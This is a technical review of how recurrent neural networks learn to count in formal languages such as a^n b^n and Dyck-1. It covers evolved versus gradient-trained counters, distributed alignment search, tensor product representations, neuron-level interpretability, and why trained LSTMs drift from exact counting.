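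For a^n b^n c^n, the network has to count down and up at the same time during the b's. Wiles and colleagues describe a second-order network that does this with two state units. During the a's, the state moves towards a fixed point at a rate of −0.725. During the b's, it moves away from another point in one direction, at −1.42, and towards it in another, at −0.762. During the c's, it moves away at −1.34. The first two rates multiply to 1.03 and the last two to 1.02. The network thus compares a's with b's along one direction and b's with c's along the other, as in the textbook two-counter machine but not in Lan and colleagues' evolved network.

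### What evolution finds when brevity does not count

All the networks so far were trained by gradient descent, and evolution by itself might produce a counter unit. Tonkes, Blair and Wiles, in *Inductive Bias in Context-Free Language Learning*, used evolutionary hill climbing to search for networks that handle a^n b^n. Each generation added a small random number to every weight of the current network. The new network replaced the old one if it handled longer strings, or if it handled the same strings with a smaller error on the next string. Every network had two sigmoid hidden units, and the search did not consider the length of the network's description.

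In 50 runs of 100,000 generations, 18 networks handled all strings up to n = 12. The signs of the self-loop weights largely determined how they moved:

| Self-loop weights | Networks | Reached n = 12 | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| both positive | 13 | 11 | steady in one direction |
| both negative | 21 | 6 | oscillating |
| one of each | 11 | 1 | about half of each kind |
| not classified, no string correct | 5 | 0 | – |

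Evolution changed the mechanism, in that most successful networks moved steadily in one direction, a solution that is rare under gradient descent and generalizes poorly there. The best network reached n = 53. A single mutation raised one steadily moving network from n = 33 to n = 45, although selection depended on no string beyond the next one.

These steadily moving networks are counters in Wiles and Elman's loose sense, because a unit's value moves in one direction as the a's come in. But the steps get smaller as the state approaches its attracting point, so no unit changes by a fixed amount.

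An earlier trial run produced a network that worked more like a program. One hidden unit counted both the a's and the b's, and the other switched between the two modes, as in the counter machine for a^n b^n. But the counting unit still oscillated. Tonkes and colleagues had not seen this solution before. Of the 11 later networks with one positive and one negative self-loop weight, only one succeeded.

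Hill climbing also works for a^n b^n c^n. In *Hill Climbing in Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning the anbncn Language*, Chalup and Blair evolved a network with three tanh hidden units that handled strings up to n = 12. It, too, counted the b's down in one dimension and up in another.

Larger experiments by Chalup and Blair (2003), in *Incremental training of first order recurrent neural networks*, suggest that the order of the training strings affects the mechanism. When training began with short strings and added longer ones, 23 of 40 networks succeeded, and 17 of those had no negative self-loop weights. When it began with strings up to n = 8, only 10 succeeded, and 9 of those had at least one negative self-loop weight. Networks without these weights generally moved steadily, while those with them oscillated and were more likely to generalize.

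Evolution alone is therefore not enough to produce a unit that adds and subtracts fixed amounts. But these experiments cannot separate the effects of brevity and the activation function. Weiss and colleagues argue that networks of sigmoid or tanh units cannot count without limit at finite precision. Lan and colleagues' search, however, could also use linear and ReLU units.

Evolved agents that count landmarks are harder to interpret. In *Evolution of Embodied Agents on a Numerical Cognition Task*, Izquierdo evolved simulated agents inspired by experiments with honeybees. An agent moves along a line, finds food at one of several identical landmarks, and must later return to the same landmark when the food is gone. The landmarks' positions vary, so the agent can't use distance to find the right one. The genetic algorithm adjusted the parameters of small networks of continuously changing sigmoid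 neurons, all connected to one another.

With three landmarks, 3 of 100 runs succeeded with three neurons, 9 with four and 10 with five. With five landmarks, one run succeeded with five neurons, two with six and none with seven. All 22 agents that solved the three-landmark task also succeeded with landmark spacings well outside those used in evolution.

Izquierdo left it to later work to explain how the agents count. All the landmarks were equally wide, so an agent could add up the stimulation it received instead of counting separate landmarks. Tests with landmarks of different widths would be needed to tell the two apart. For now, the evidence that these agents count is only behavioural.

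### Whether a distance is a counter

Researchers in this group have described the mechanism differently. Wiles and Elman wrote of counting "without a counter", and the 1995 technical report calls it "neither a stack nor a counter", but Rodriguez and Elman (1999), in *Watching the Transients*, view such a network as a limited counter.

The mathematics supports the last description. In the example with rates of 0.5 and 2, the distance after k unmatched a's is 2^−k, so

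k = −log2(distance)

Each a raises this quantity by 1 and each b lowers it by 1. Other matched rates change the base of the logarithm but not the rule. The network multiplies, and taking logarithms turns that multiplication into the addition an ordinary counter performs.

Wiles and Elman object that nobody can read the current count from the network's state, just as a snapshot of a child on a swing does not show how many times the child has swung. But a network that ends every string correctly up to n = 18 must be in a different state after each number of a's. They concede that during the b's the state does show how many b's are still due. It no longer shows how many a's there were, but the counter in Lan and colleagues' network doesn't show that during the b's either.

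The 1995 technical report gives a better reason to call the mechanism something else. In a counter machine, the control states and the counter are separate parts, so either can be changed without changing the other. In an oscillating network, the position of the hidden state represents both the control state and the count, so neither can be removed without affecting the other. This argument applies less to spirals, and hardly at all to the network from Tonkes and colleagues' trial run.

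Reading a trained network as a counter is also only approximately correct. Lan and colleagues could prove their counter right for every n, but if a trained network's rates multiply to 1.03, its weights imply that the count will eventually fail, even in exact arithmetic.

How much this matters depends on what a description is for. Wiles and colleagues note that a network that handles a^n b^n up to n = 49 can be described exactly as a machine with 100 states. They prefer the description by matched rates because it is shorter and explains why the network generalizes beyond its training strings. *Bridging Neural and Symbolic Computation* emphasizes the limits and argues that recurrent networks trained at finite precision work more like finite-state machines than stack machines.

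Kolen's worry that the observer supplies the symbols applies only partly here. To read the count, an observer has to locate the fixed point, find the direction in which the distance from it shrinks or grows, and take the logarithm of that distance. The weights determine the point, the direction and the rate, so the observer does not choose them. But in the network that reached n = 16, the direction of growth mixes both hidden units, so neither unit holds the count by itself.

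## The case that symbols lie in directions of activity, not in single units

In a network with two hidden units, a researcher can work out from the weights which direction stores the count. This is much harder with a hundred units, so researchers usually search by experiment, changing the hidden state along a candidate direction and checking whether the network then behaves as if the count had changed. Grant and colleagues did this with GRUs and LSTMs and found directions that act much like the variables of a counting program, although single units in those networks do not.

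### Two programs for repeating a quantity

Each sequence in their task has between 1 and 20 demonstration symbols, then a trigger symbol, then the same number of response symbols and an end symbol. Training left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17. Most networks had 128 hidden units, and the researchers analysed each network only after it got more than 99 percent of sequences right. The tests show that the networks could handle the four missing quantities, but they included no quantity above 20, so they don't show whether the networks could count further.

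In the multi-object version of the task, the demonstration uses three different symbols and the response uses a fourth. In the same-object version, the demonstration and response use the same single symbol, and only the trigger separates them.

Two programs solve both versions. The up-down program keeps one count, which rises during the demonstration and falls during the response, and stops when the count reaches zero. The up-up program counts the demonstration symbols and the response symbols separately and stops when the two counts are equal. Both also keep a phase, which records whether the trigger has appeared. After five demonstration symbols and three responses, the up-down program holds 2, while the up-up program holds 5 and 3. Their outputs are always the same, so only an intervention inside the network can provide evidence for one over the other.

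### How distributed alignment search works

Suppose a network with two hidden units has to store a count k and a phase p, which is −1 before the trigger and +1 after it. It stores k + p in one unit and k − p in the other. Run A has a count of 5 before the trigger, so its units hold 4 and 6. Run B has a count of 2 after the trigger, so its units hold 3 and 1.

The sum of the units depends only on the count, and their difference depends only on the phase. If an experimenter copies only the first unit from run B into run A, the units hold 3 and 6, which corresponds to a count of 4.5 and a phase of −1.5, a state the program never produces. To give run A a count of 2 without changing its phase, the experimenter has to change both units, setting them to 1 and 3.

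Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically. It rotates the hidden state into new coordinates, replaces some of these with the values from another run, and rotates the result back:

h_new = Q⁻¹ ( (I − D) Q h_target + D Q h_source )

Here Q is the rotation, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate that supposedly holds the variable and a 0 for every other. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts Q on 10,000 pairs of runs until the network behaves as the program would after the same swap. The experimenters then measure success on 1,000 new pairs, counting a trial as correct only if the network gets every remaining response and the end symbol right.

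A rotation can only separate variables whose directions are at right angles. Suppose a network stored the count k in one unit and k + p in the other, where p is the phase. Changing the count would then change both units, while changing the phase would change only the second. These two directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can swap the count without disturbing the phase. Grant and colleagues therefore also tried a more flexible linear map, which replaces the rotation Q with an invertible matrix and a constant shift.

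### Which program fits

The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy in percent for the count in the up-down program and for both counts in the up-up program.

| Network | Map | Task | Up-down count | Up-up demonstration count | Up-up response count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | rotation | multi-object | 94.6 | 48.1 | 41.7 |
| LSTM | rotation | multi-object | 99.3 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GRU | rotation | same-object | 37.0 | 25.0 | 40.2 |
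| LSTM | rotation | same-object | 95.8 | 86.0 | 80.1 |
| GRU | linear | multi-object | 99.1 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| LSTM | linear | multi-object | 99.3 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| GRU | linear | same-object | 99.1 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| LSTM | linear | same-object | 99.2 | 98.5 | 97.0 |

With a rotation, the results for the multi-object networks clearly favour the up-down program. In a plot of one such GRU, the state moves along a line during the demonstration, jumps sideways at the trigger, and moves back along a parallel line during the response, as the program would suggest.

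These swaps replaced 16 or 64 coordinates at once, so they alone do not show that the count lies in one direction. But with the linear map, swapping a single coordinate was enough to reach 94.4 percent on the count in the multi-object GRUs and 92.4 percent in the LSTMs.

The contrast with single units is sharpest in the LSTM with 20 units. Moving its state along one learned direction worked in 82.6 percent of trials, while copying the two units that visibly tracked the count worked in 39.9 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the direction, because gradient descent fitted it to thousands of examples, whereas the researchers picked the two units from a plot. Another of the 190 possible pairs might have worked better. Each LSTM unit also has two values, its output and its memory cell. If the researchers copied only the outputs, the memory cells could still have held the old count.

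In this LSTM, the direction's value does not match the program exactly. It changes in integer-like steps during the demonstration, but takes one extra step at the trigger and moves back two steps at the first response.

In the same-object GRUs, no rotation gave a good fit to either program. One reason may be that the same symbol has to raise the count before the trigger and lower it afterwards, so the network cannot add a fixed amount for each symbol. In a plot of one of these GRUs, the trigger moves the state back to the start of a parallel line. The state then moves in the same direction as before, at a speed that depends on the quantity.

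Grant and colleagues wrote a third program to match this plot. Its value rises by 1 for each demonstration symbol, returns to 0 at the trigger, and then rises in steps of 20 divided by the quantity until it reaches 20. After five demonstration symbols, for example, the value goes through 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. This program fitted better than the others under a rotation, at 58.1 percent, but it is still wrong on many trials.

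### Graded errors and the course of training

In the multi-object GRUs, the accuracy of swaps fell smoothly as the counts got larger and as the difference between the old and new counts increased. An exact counter would not behave like this, so Grant and colleagues call the variables graded, or symbol-like. They compare the pattern to psychology results showing that people judge numbers less accurately when the numbers are large.

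Uneven practice may explain some of the errors. A network passes through a count of 1 in every demonstration but reaches 20 only when the quantity is 20. With sixteen quantities in the training set, it therefore holds a count of 1 during demonstrations sixteen times as often as a count of 20. The data used to fit the rotation were uneven in the same way, so some errors may come from the fitted map rather than the network.

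The variable appeared early in training. In GRUs of several sizes, interchange accuracy began to rise from zero at about the same point as task accuracy, and the two levelled off together. If the networks had first learned each quantity separately and combined the solutions later, one would expect interchange accuracy to lag. Wider networks also tended to fit the symbolic account better. Grant and colleagues suggest that with more dimensions, the directions for the count and the phase are more likely to end up at right angles.

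### When two programs fit

The linear map removes the failures in the same-object GRUs, but it also removes most of the difference between the programs. In those networks it fits the up-down count in 99.1 percent of trials and both counts of the up-up program in more than 97 percent. A good fit therefore does not show which program a network uses. Grant and colleagues point out that the up-down count is the difference between the two up-up counts, so a map that can mix variables can compute it from them.

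The demonstration and response counts cannot be recovered from their difference alone. A network that kept only the difference would be in the same state after five demonstration symbols and three responses as after three and one. No map could recover 5 from that state in one case and 3 in the other, as the up-up swaps require. The same-object GRUs must therefore keep both numbers in some form. But they might never use them separately, because raising the demonstration count by one delays the end of the sequence exactly as raising the difference by one does.

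The map can't fit every program. For the third program it reached only 89.4 percent in a same-object GRU and 72.2 percent in a multi-object one. Grant and colleagues had based this program on a plot of the same-object network's activity, yet it fitted worse than the up-down program, which did not resemble the plot.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that many methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and it recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. The worry is reasonable here, since a rotation in 128 dimensions has 8,128 adjustable numbers. But Grant and colleagues did compare rival programs. Their training curves are also a partial control, because the fitted rotations scored about zero near the start of training, when the weights were still close to random.

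### Letters and their positions

A network that counts has to store only one or two numbers. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied networks that have to remember a whole list. In one experiment, a GRU reads up to six letters, compresses them into a single vector, and passes it to a second GRU that writes the list backwards.

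Adding up one vector per letter would not be enough, because QMZ and ZMQ would get the same sum. A tensor product representation solves this by giving each letter (the filler) a vector f and each position (the role) a vector r. It multiplies every number in f by every number in r, which gives a table of products for each pair, and then adds the tables:

E = W ( Σ f_i ⊗ r_i ) + b

The matrix W and the constant b turn the summed table into a vector of the right length.

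McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the vectors from the first GRU, then gave the second GRU the equation's output in place of the real vector. When each role combined the position from the left with the position from the right, the second GRU wrote the correct reversed list at least 99.98 percent of the time in each of ten networks. Roles based only on the position from the right worked nearly as well, but those based only on the position from the left did poorly, as one would expect of a network that has to begin with the last letter.

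They also edited single letters. To change the third letter from Z to U, they subtracted the equation's vector for "Z in third place" and added the one for "U in third place". This edit changed every number in the hidden state by a precise amount, and the network then almost always behaved as if it had read U. They extended the method to large language models, and in one of these, 31 kinds of edit worked 90.3 percent of the time on average.

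McCoy and colleagues tested whether the equation had simply memorized a separate vector for every letter in every place. They fitted it without certain pairs, such as C in third place, and then used it on lists that contained them. If the network stored each pair separately, the equation could only guess where to put the unfamiliar letters, and with three of them it would be right one time in six. When a list contained several unfamiliar pairs, average accuracy was well above this level in all but one of the combinations of network design and task.

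Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, found evidence of the same structure without fitting an equation. They took a recurrent network's hidden state after the sequence 2 1 7, subtracted the state after 3 1 0 and added the state after 3 5 0. If each number in each position has its own direction, the result should be close to the state after 2 5 7. For sequences of six numbers, the state closest to the result was the predicted one 99.2 percent of the time.

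These studies face the same difficulty as the flexible linear map. As McCoy and colleagues acknowledge, an equation that uses both left and right positions can perfectly imitate a network that uses only one of them, so a successful fit does not show which roles the network uses. The equation also describes the finished hidden state but not how the network builds it letter by letter. It gives the variables of a program but not its rules, whereas the proofs for the evolved networks give both. The lists have at most six letters, so these experiments do not require unbounded memory.

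### Addition as rotation

Some networks use unexpected variables. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, trained a recurrent network with 256 tanh units to add two numbers modulo 113, so the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 113. Training used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the network learned to answer the rest correctly.

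The network represents each number as a position on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and because angles repeat after a full turn, the sum is taken modulo 113. This network used six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54), and the same six appeared in its input weights, hidden states and output weights.

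Six cosines and six sines make twelve directions, and Rangamani found that the input and output weights each needed only twelve components to keep the accuracy at 100 percent, although the weights from the hidden state to itself needed 32. In the final hidden state, the activity along the relevant directions matched the cosine and sine of the summed angle with an error of 0.3 to 1.7 percent.

Rangamani then removed frequencies from the output weights:

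| Frequencies removed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| any one | 99.4 to 100 |
| two | 100 |
| three | 87.3 |
| four | 28.3 |
| five | 6.2 |
| all six | 0.9 |

The last figure is what guessing among 113 answers would give. One frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, but its circle has 113 points, and neighbouring points are so close that a small error leads to the wrong answer. Two sums that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so using several circles makes a wrong answer much less likely.

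This network has a precise symbolic reading, and the removals provide causal evidence for it. The sum is represented as an angle in each of six planes, so no single unit holds it, and there is no direction along which it rises in equal steps. The task is also small. The network takes only two numbers and an equals sign as input, and never has to carry a result further.

### Evidence for single units

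The strongest recent evidence for reading single units comes from large language models. Most of these are transformers, which use all earlier words at every step instead of passing a single hidden state forward. Their layers contain MLP neurons, units that each apply an activation function to a weighted sum of inputs. Many researchers concluded that these neurons mix unrelated concepts, so they trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to split the activity into directions that mix concepts less.

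Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still start from this view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, where they describe each neuron as contributing to several features of the computation, depending on the context.

Cammarata argued the opposite in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases, and estimates that in one model, Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of cases have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. An automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, but calls the view a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on what counts as one job. During training, one neuron responded first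 to "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself". Cammarata would count these as one job that has branched out, though someone else could reasonably count two.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report measurements that depend less on such judgements. In a related model, they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations at every step, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using only these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages in which a neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

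A small active share can still be a large number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the first measurement on 23 models with the same permitted rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. One neuron promotes the name John both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem to mix two topics, but its output is the same for both. This narrows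 the disagreement with Turner and colleagues, because a neuron can serve several purposes in different contexts but only one at a time.

### One job per unit, or one unit per job

A unit can have a single job and still share that job with many other units. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to that fact. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Yet it takes about 100 of these neurons to control whether a verb agrees with its subject, which depends on a single yes-or-no fact about the subject. So no single neuron acts as the variable for that fact, even if each one is readable.

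The two units in Grant and colleagues' small LSTM fit this description, since a researcher who looked only at their function might well have called them counter units. Findings about readable neurons and findings about directions can therefore both be right, even about the same network.

The kind of unit also matters. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects transformers to store many concepts in overlapping directions in the residual stream, the vector that passes information between layers, but not in their MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that overlap everywhere would cause too much noise and that the residual stream needs compression more. In a recurrent network, the same hidden units apply activation functions and carry the memory, so results about MLP neurons are only weak evidence about where a GRU keeps its count.

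Selecting evolved networks for short descriptions favours one unit per job. The two counters in Lan and colleagues' a^n b^n c^n network take both negative and positive values without distorting them, so they must be linear. One could replace them with two other linear units, one holding their sum and the other their difference. The predictions would stay the same, and each new unit would still change by a fixed amount for every symbol. But each new unit would need input from both the a's and the c's, and the outputs for b and for the end of the string would each need input from both units. This adds four connections, each taking at least 11 bits. A search that scores description length would therefore reject the mixed version, while training on prediction error alone would not favour either version.

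## Whether gradient training finds an exact counter

A network trained on prediction error can behave like a counter on every string in its training data and still count slightly wrong. Mathematically, an LSTM can count exactly with the right weights, but experiments are needed to tell whether gradient descent finds such weights. Trained LSTMs often come close, but nearly all those that researchers tested on long enough strings failed.

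### An LSTM that counts exactly

An LSTM unit has a memory cell c and an output h. At each step it computes three gates, which lie between 0 and 1, and a candidate value between −1 and 1:

- forget gate: f(t) = σ(W_f·x(t) + U_f·h(t−1) + b_f)
- input gate: i(t) = σ(W_i·x(t) + U_i·h(t−1) + b_i)
- output gate: o(t) = σ(W_o·x(t) + U_o·h(t−1) + b_o)
- candidate: g(t) = tanh(W_g·x(t) + U_g·h(t−1) + b_g)

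It then updates the cell and the output:

c(t) = f(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·g(t)

h(t) = o(t)·tanh(c(t))

The forget gate acts as the weight of the cell's self-loop. If the forget and input gates are both 1, the update becomes c(t) = c(t−1) + g(t), so the cell keeps a running sum of the candidate values g. Weiss and colleagues proposed this as a general recipe for counting. In 2024, Lan and colleagues used it to build a "golden" network for a^n b^n, a network known to give the right probabilities for every string. They set the biases of both gates to 127, so both gates are practically 1. The candidate for the counting cell receives +127 for an a and −127 for a b, so g is practically +1 or −1.

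The golden network has three cells. The third holds the count, and the other two hold a constant 1 from the start marker onwards. The output gate lets through one cell at a time: the first at the start marker, the second after an a, and the count after a b. On aabb the network goes through these values:

| Symbol read | g for the count | Count | Outputs of the three cells | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
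| start | 0 | 0 | 0.76, 0, 0 | a 0.7, end 0.3 |
| a | +1 | 1 | 0, 0.76, 0 | a 0.7, b 0.3 |
| a | +1 | 2 | 0, 0.76, 0 | a 0.7, b 0.3 |
| b | −1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0.76 | b |
| b | −1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | end |

(In this version of the language, the empty string is legal.)

After a b, the correct prediction depends only on whether the count is above 0. Tanh is enough to separate these cases, since it gives 0 for a count of 0 and at least 0.76 for any larger whole number. The final softmax still gives an impossible symbol a probability of up to about 0.00006.

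A GRU cannot count in this way. Its update is

h(t) = z·h(t−1) + (1 − z)·h̃(t)

where the gate z lies between 0 and 1 and the candidate h̃ between −1 and 1. With z = 1 the unit keeps its value but adds nothing. With z = 0.9 it can add up to 0.1, but it loses a tenth of what it held. Its value therefore never leaves the range from −1 to 1. As Weiss and colleagues note, an LSTM whose input gate always equals 1 minus its forget gate has the same problem. They add that a GRU could record a count by dividing its value by a fixed number at each symbol, but it couldn't multiply the value back up, so counting down would need a second unit. Their trained GRU began to accept strings with one b too many at n = 39, although its training strings went up to n = 100.

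### Which weights count exactly

In *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023) proved which weights make a single linear unit count brackets exactly. Suppose an opening bracket adds *a* to the unit, a closing bracket adds *b*, and the self-loop has weight *u*. The unit ends at 0 on exactly those strings with equally many opening and closing brackets if and only if *u* = 1 and *b* = −*a*, where *a* is not 0.

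A few short strings are enough to show that these conditions are necessary:

1. A single bracket of either kind is unbalanced, so neither a nor b can be 0.
2. The string leaves b + ua, which must be 0, so b = −ua.
3. The string (()) then leaves ua(u² − 1), which must also be 0, so u is 1 or −1.
4. The string (( leaves a + ua, which must not be 0, so u is not −1.

They are also sufficient, because with u = 1 and b = −a the unit's value always equals a times the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets.

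A linear unit also returns to 0 on )(, so it cannot recognize Dyck-1. A ReLU unit comes closer, and *What Really Counts* (El-Naggar, 2024) gives three conditions for it: u = 1, b = −a and a > 0. If a closing bracket arrives when nothing is open, the unit stays at 0. It therefore accepts every string in which all opening brackets are eventually closed, even if there are extra closing brackets. The counter in the evolved a^n b^n network meets all three conditions, with a = 1, b = −1 and u = 1.

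The proof uses strings of at most four symbols. If a linear unit gave exactly 0 on the right short strings and on no others, it would count correctly at every length, so short training strings don't by themselves rule out an exact counter. But training compares the network's output with a target, and a stored value near 0 gives almost the same output as 0, so the value doesn't have to be exact.

### How small errors grow

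Suppose a counter has a self-loop of 0.99 instead of 1, but still adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. It predicts the end of the string when its value reaches 0 or less:

| a's read | Value after the a's | b's until the value is 0 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.90 | 5 |
| 10 | 9.56 | 10 |
| 11 | 10.47 | 10 |
| 20 | 18.21 | 17 |
| 100 | 63.40 | 49 |

Up to n = 10 this counter makes no mistakes. After 5 a's and 5 b's it holds −0.24 instead of 0, which is close enough. But after 100 a's it ends the string less than halfway through the b's. Its value cannot exceed 100, so 69 b's are enough to bring it to 0 no matter how many a's came before.

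If the self-loop is 1 − d, the value after n a's and n b's is

−(1 − (1 − d)^n)² / d

which is roughly −d·n² while d·n is small. The counter fails when this error reaches about 1, so it works up to an n of about 1/√d. Counting ten times as far requires a leak a hundred times smaller. A leak of 0.01 allows counts up to 10, and a leak of one in a million allows counts up to about 1,000.

Unequal steps cause an error that grows in proportion to n rather than n². Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that rises by 0.99 for one symbol and falls by 0.98 for the other, so each pair of symbols adds an error of 0.01. This error makes the network accept too many b's, as their LSTM did beyond n = 256.

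The sigmoid makes a small leak hard to remove. The forget gate needs an input of 4.6 to reach 0.99 and 13.8 to reach 0.999999. The sigmoid also flattens as the gate approaches 1, so each step of gradient descent changes the gate less. As the leak shrinks, it also causes less error on the training strings, so there is less for training to correct. With a leak of 0.0002 and strings up to n = 21, the count is never off by more than about 0.09.

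### What trained networks have achieved

Early results suggested that gradient training could find an exact counter. Besides the LSTM that handled a^n b^n up to n = 1,000, Gers and Schmidhuber trained one on a^n b^n c^n with n up to 40, and according to the 2023 overview by Lan and colleagues it was correct up to n = 500. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, LSTMs were almost perfect on Dyck-1 strings of up to 100 symbols, and one hidden unit was practically enough. The GRUs had a median score of 84 percent on the same strings, and the Elman networks 7 percent. The paper concluded that LSTMs "can indeed perform unbounded dynamic counting".

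Strings of 100 brackets are a weak test of exact counting because they rarely nest deeply. In similar data used by El-Naggar, strings reached an average maximum depth of 8.5 open brackets in the training set and only about 14 in strings of 52 to 100 symbols. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) therefore used much longer strings, and the networks failed on most of them. El-Naggar reports that no LSTM accepted a single string of 1,000 symbols, even after longer training. A ReLU network performed best in these experiments.

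The three designs failed at different points on a string of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. Most LSTMs went wrong shortly before the last bracket, as a leaking counter would. ReLU networks mostly went wrong at the last bracket, because the count had not yet fallen to 0. GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began. On a quick inspection, El-Naggar found only a few networks with any fully open or fully closed gates, though Weiss and colleagues had expected LSTMs to reach both fairly easily.

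The strongest older result comes from training with a Kalman filter instead of ordinary gradient descent. Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained small LSTMs on a^n b^n c^n with n up to 10 (*Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*). Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent were correct up to n = 28 on average and 52 at best. A Kalman filter also uses the derivatives of the network's outputs, but combines them with a running estimate of how uncertain each weight is. With one setting of the filter, the average rose to 434. With another, one network was correct up to n = 10,000, the largest n tested.

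These LSTMs generally used one cell to compare a's with b's and the other to compare b's with c's. Each counter went up in slightly smaller steps than it came down. If unequal steps were the only error, reaching n = 10,000 would require the two step sizes to agree to within about one part in ten thousand. So training with derivatives can come very close to an exact counter. Lan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no network trained by gradient descent that did well on strings orders of magnitude longer than its training strings. These LSTMs qualify that remark, though they were trained with a Kalman filter, which is neither plain gradient descent nor a search over discrete weights.

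These experiments are hard to compare because the networks received different information. Gers and Schmidhuber showed the network all the symbols that could legally come next. Weiss and colleagues provided both legal and illegal strings. Lan and colleagues showed it only the symbol that actually came next, which makes learning harder. Their 2023 benchmark ties the size of the test to the amount of training data. To score 2, a network may train on 500 strings and must then be correct on the next 2,000. On this benchmark, adding a stack or similar memory to a network helped, but it still generalized only partially and slowly.

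### The 2024 search

Lan and colleagues then searched for a good a^n b^n network among LSTMs of the same size as their golden network. They trained 3,360 configurations, combining four training set sizes, two ways of setting the initial weights, seven choices of weight penalty, four rates of dropout (randomly switching off units during training), three rules for stopping early and five random seeds.

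The selected network had the lowest loss on a separate validation set. Its training strings went up to n = 21, and the validation strings ran from n = 22 to n = 71. The network accepted every string up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. It therefore failed just beyond the longest string that influenced its selection, though the long strings had very little influence. One cell visibly counted, but its value fell slightly below 0 before the end of the string. The network also gave slightly wrong probabilities at the start of strings, probably because it had overfitted the most common short ones.

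On all strings up to n = 1,500, the network's deterministic accuracy was 77.3 percent. It counts, but it ends long strings much too early. A network that never counted and always predicted another b would have scored 99.9 percent.

The score also suggests what kind of error the network makes. Suppose the network predicts the end whenever its count is 0 or less, and first fails at n = 73. If each b lowered the count by slightly more than each a raised it, the network would predict the end of every long string about 1.4 percent too early and score 98.6 percent. If the steps were equal but the self-loop were about 0.9998, so that the count leaked slightly at each step, it would score about 84 percent. The actual score is lower still, so a leak may not be the whole explanation, but it fits much better than unequal steps. The other two cells might also contribute to the count, but Lan and colleagues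 did not work out what they do.

### Training away from the right weights

Gradient descent can move a unit away from exact counting even when it starts at the right weights, so stopping too soon can't be the only reason it fails to find an exact counter. El-Naggar trained single ReLU units that already satisfied all three conditions. Before training, they were correct on every test string. After 30 passes through 10,000 Dyck-1 strings, with squared error as the loss, they were correct on an average of 1.2 percent of the 1,000-symbol strings.

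El-Naggar also varied the self-loop and the ratio of the two step sizes in small increments around the correct values. The correct network counted furthest but did not have the lowest loss under either squared error or cross-entropy. Lan and colleagues found a similar mismatch for the golden LSTM under the usual weight penalties.

El-Naggar doesn't explain the mismatch, but the output function is probably part of the cause. A sigmoid never reaches a target of exactly 0 or 1, so even a correct network has some error left to reduce. At about 95 percent of positions in these training strings, some bracket is open, and a count that is slightly too high brings the output closer to its target of 1. It makes the output worse only at the other 5 percent. A small upward error can therefore lower the total loss, which is consistent with the trained ReLU units mostly failing by counting too high.

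El-Naggar's experiments with an output clipped to the range from 0 to 1 support this explanation. Networks that started with the correct weights for an exact counter kept them. A clipped output can equal its target exactly, and the error is then zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. But networks that started with random weights learned less well with clipping than with a sigmoid.

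El-Naggar and colleagues trained linear units on strings of 2, 4 or 8 brackets. Longer strings also brought the self-loop weight and the ratio of the steps closer to the exact conditions, but they never met them.

### How the number format matters

The limits of computer arithmetic also explain an apparent contradiction in the theory. Weiss and colleagues argue that ReLU networks can count without limit at finite precision, while *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that finite-precision ReLU networks with one hidden layer are exactly as powerful as finite-state machines. The proof applies to units with finitely many values, but unlimited counting requires a value that can keep growing.

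Nowak and colleagues show that the choice of number format can matter even when every format is finite. They studied diagonal state-space models, which are recurrent networks where each unit multiplies its previous value by a number and adds an input. The task was modular counting, or keeping only the remainder of a count, such as whether it is odd or even. If the multipliers cannot be negative, these networks cannot count modulo any even number in floating-point arithmetic, but they can count modulo every even number with unsigned integers.

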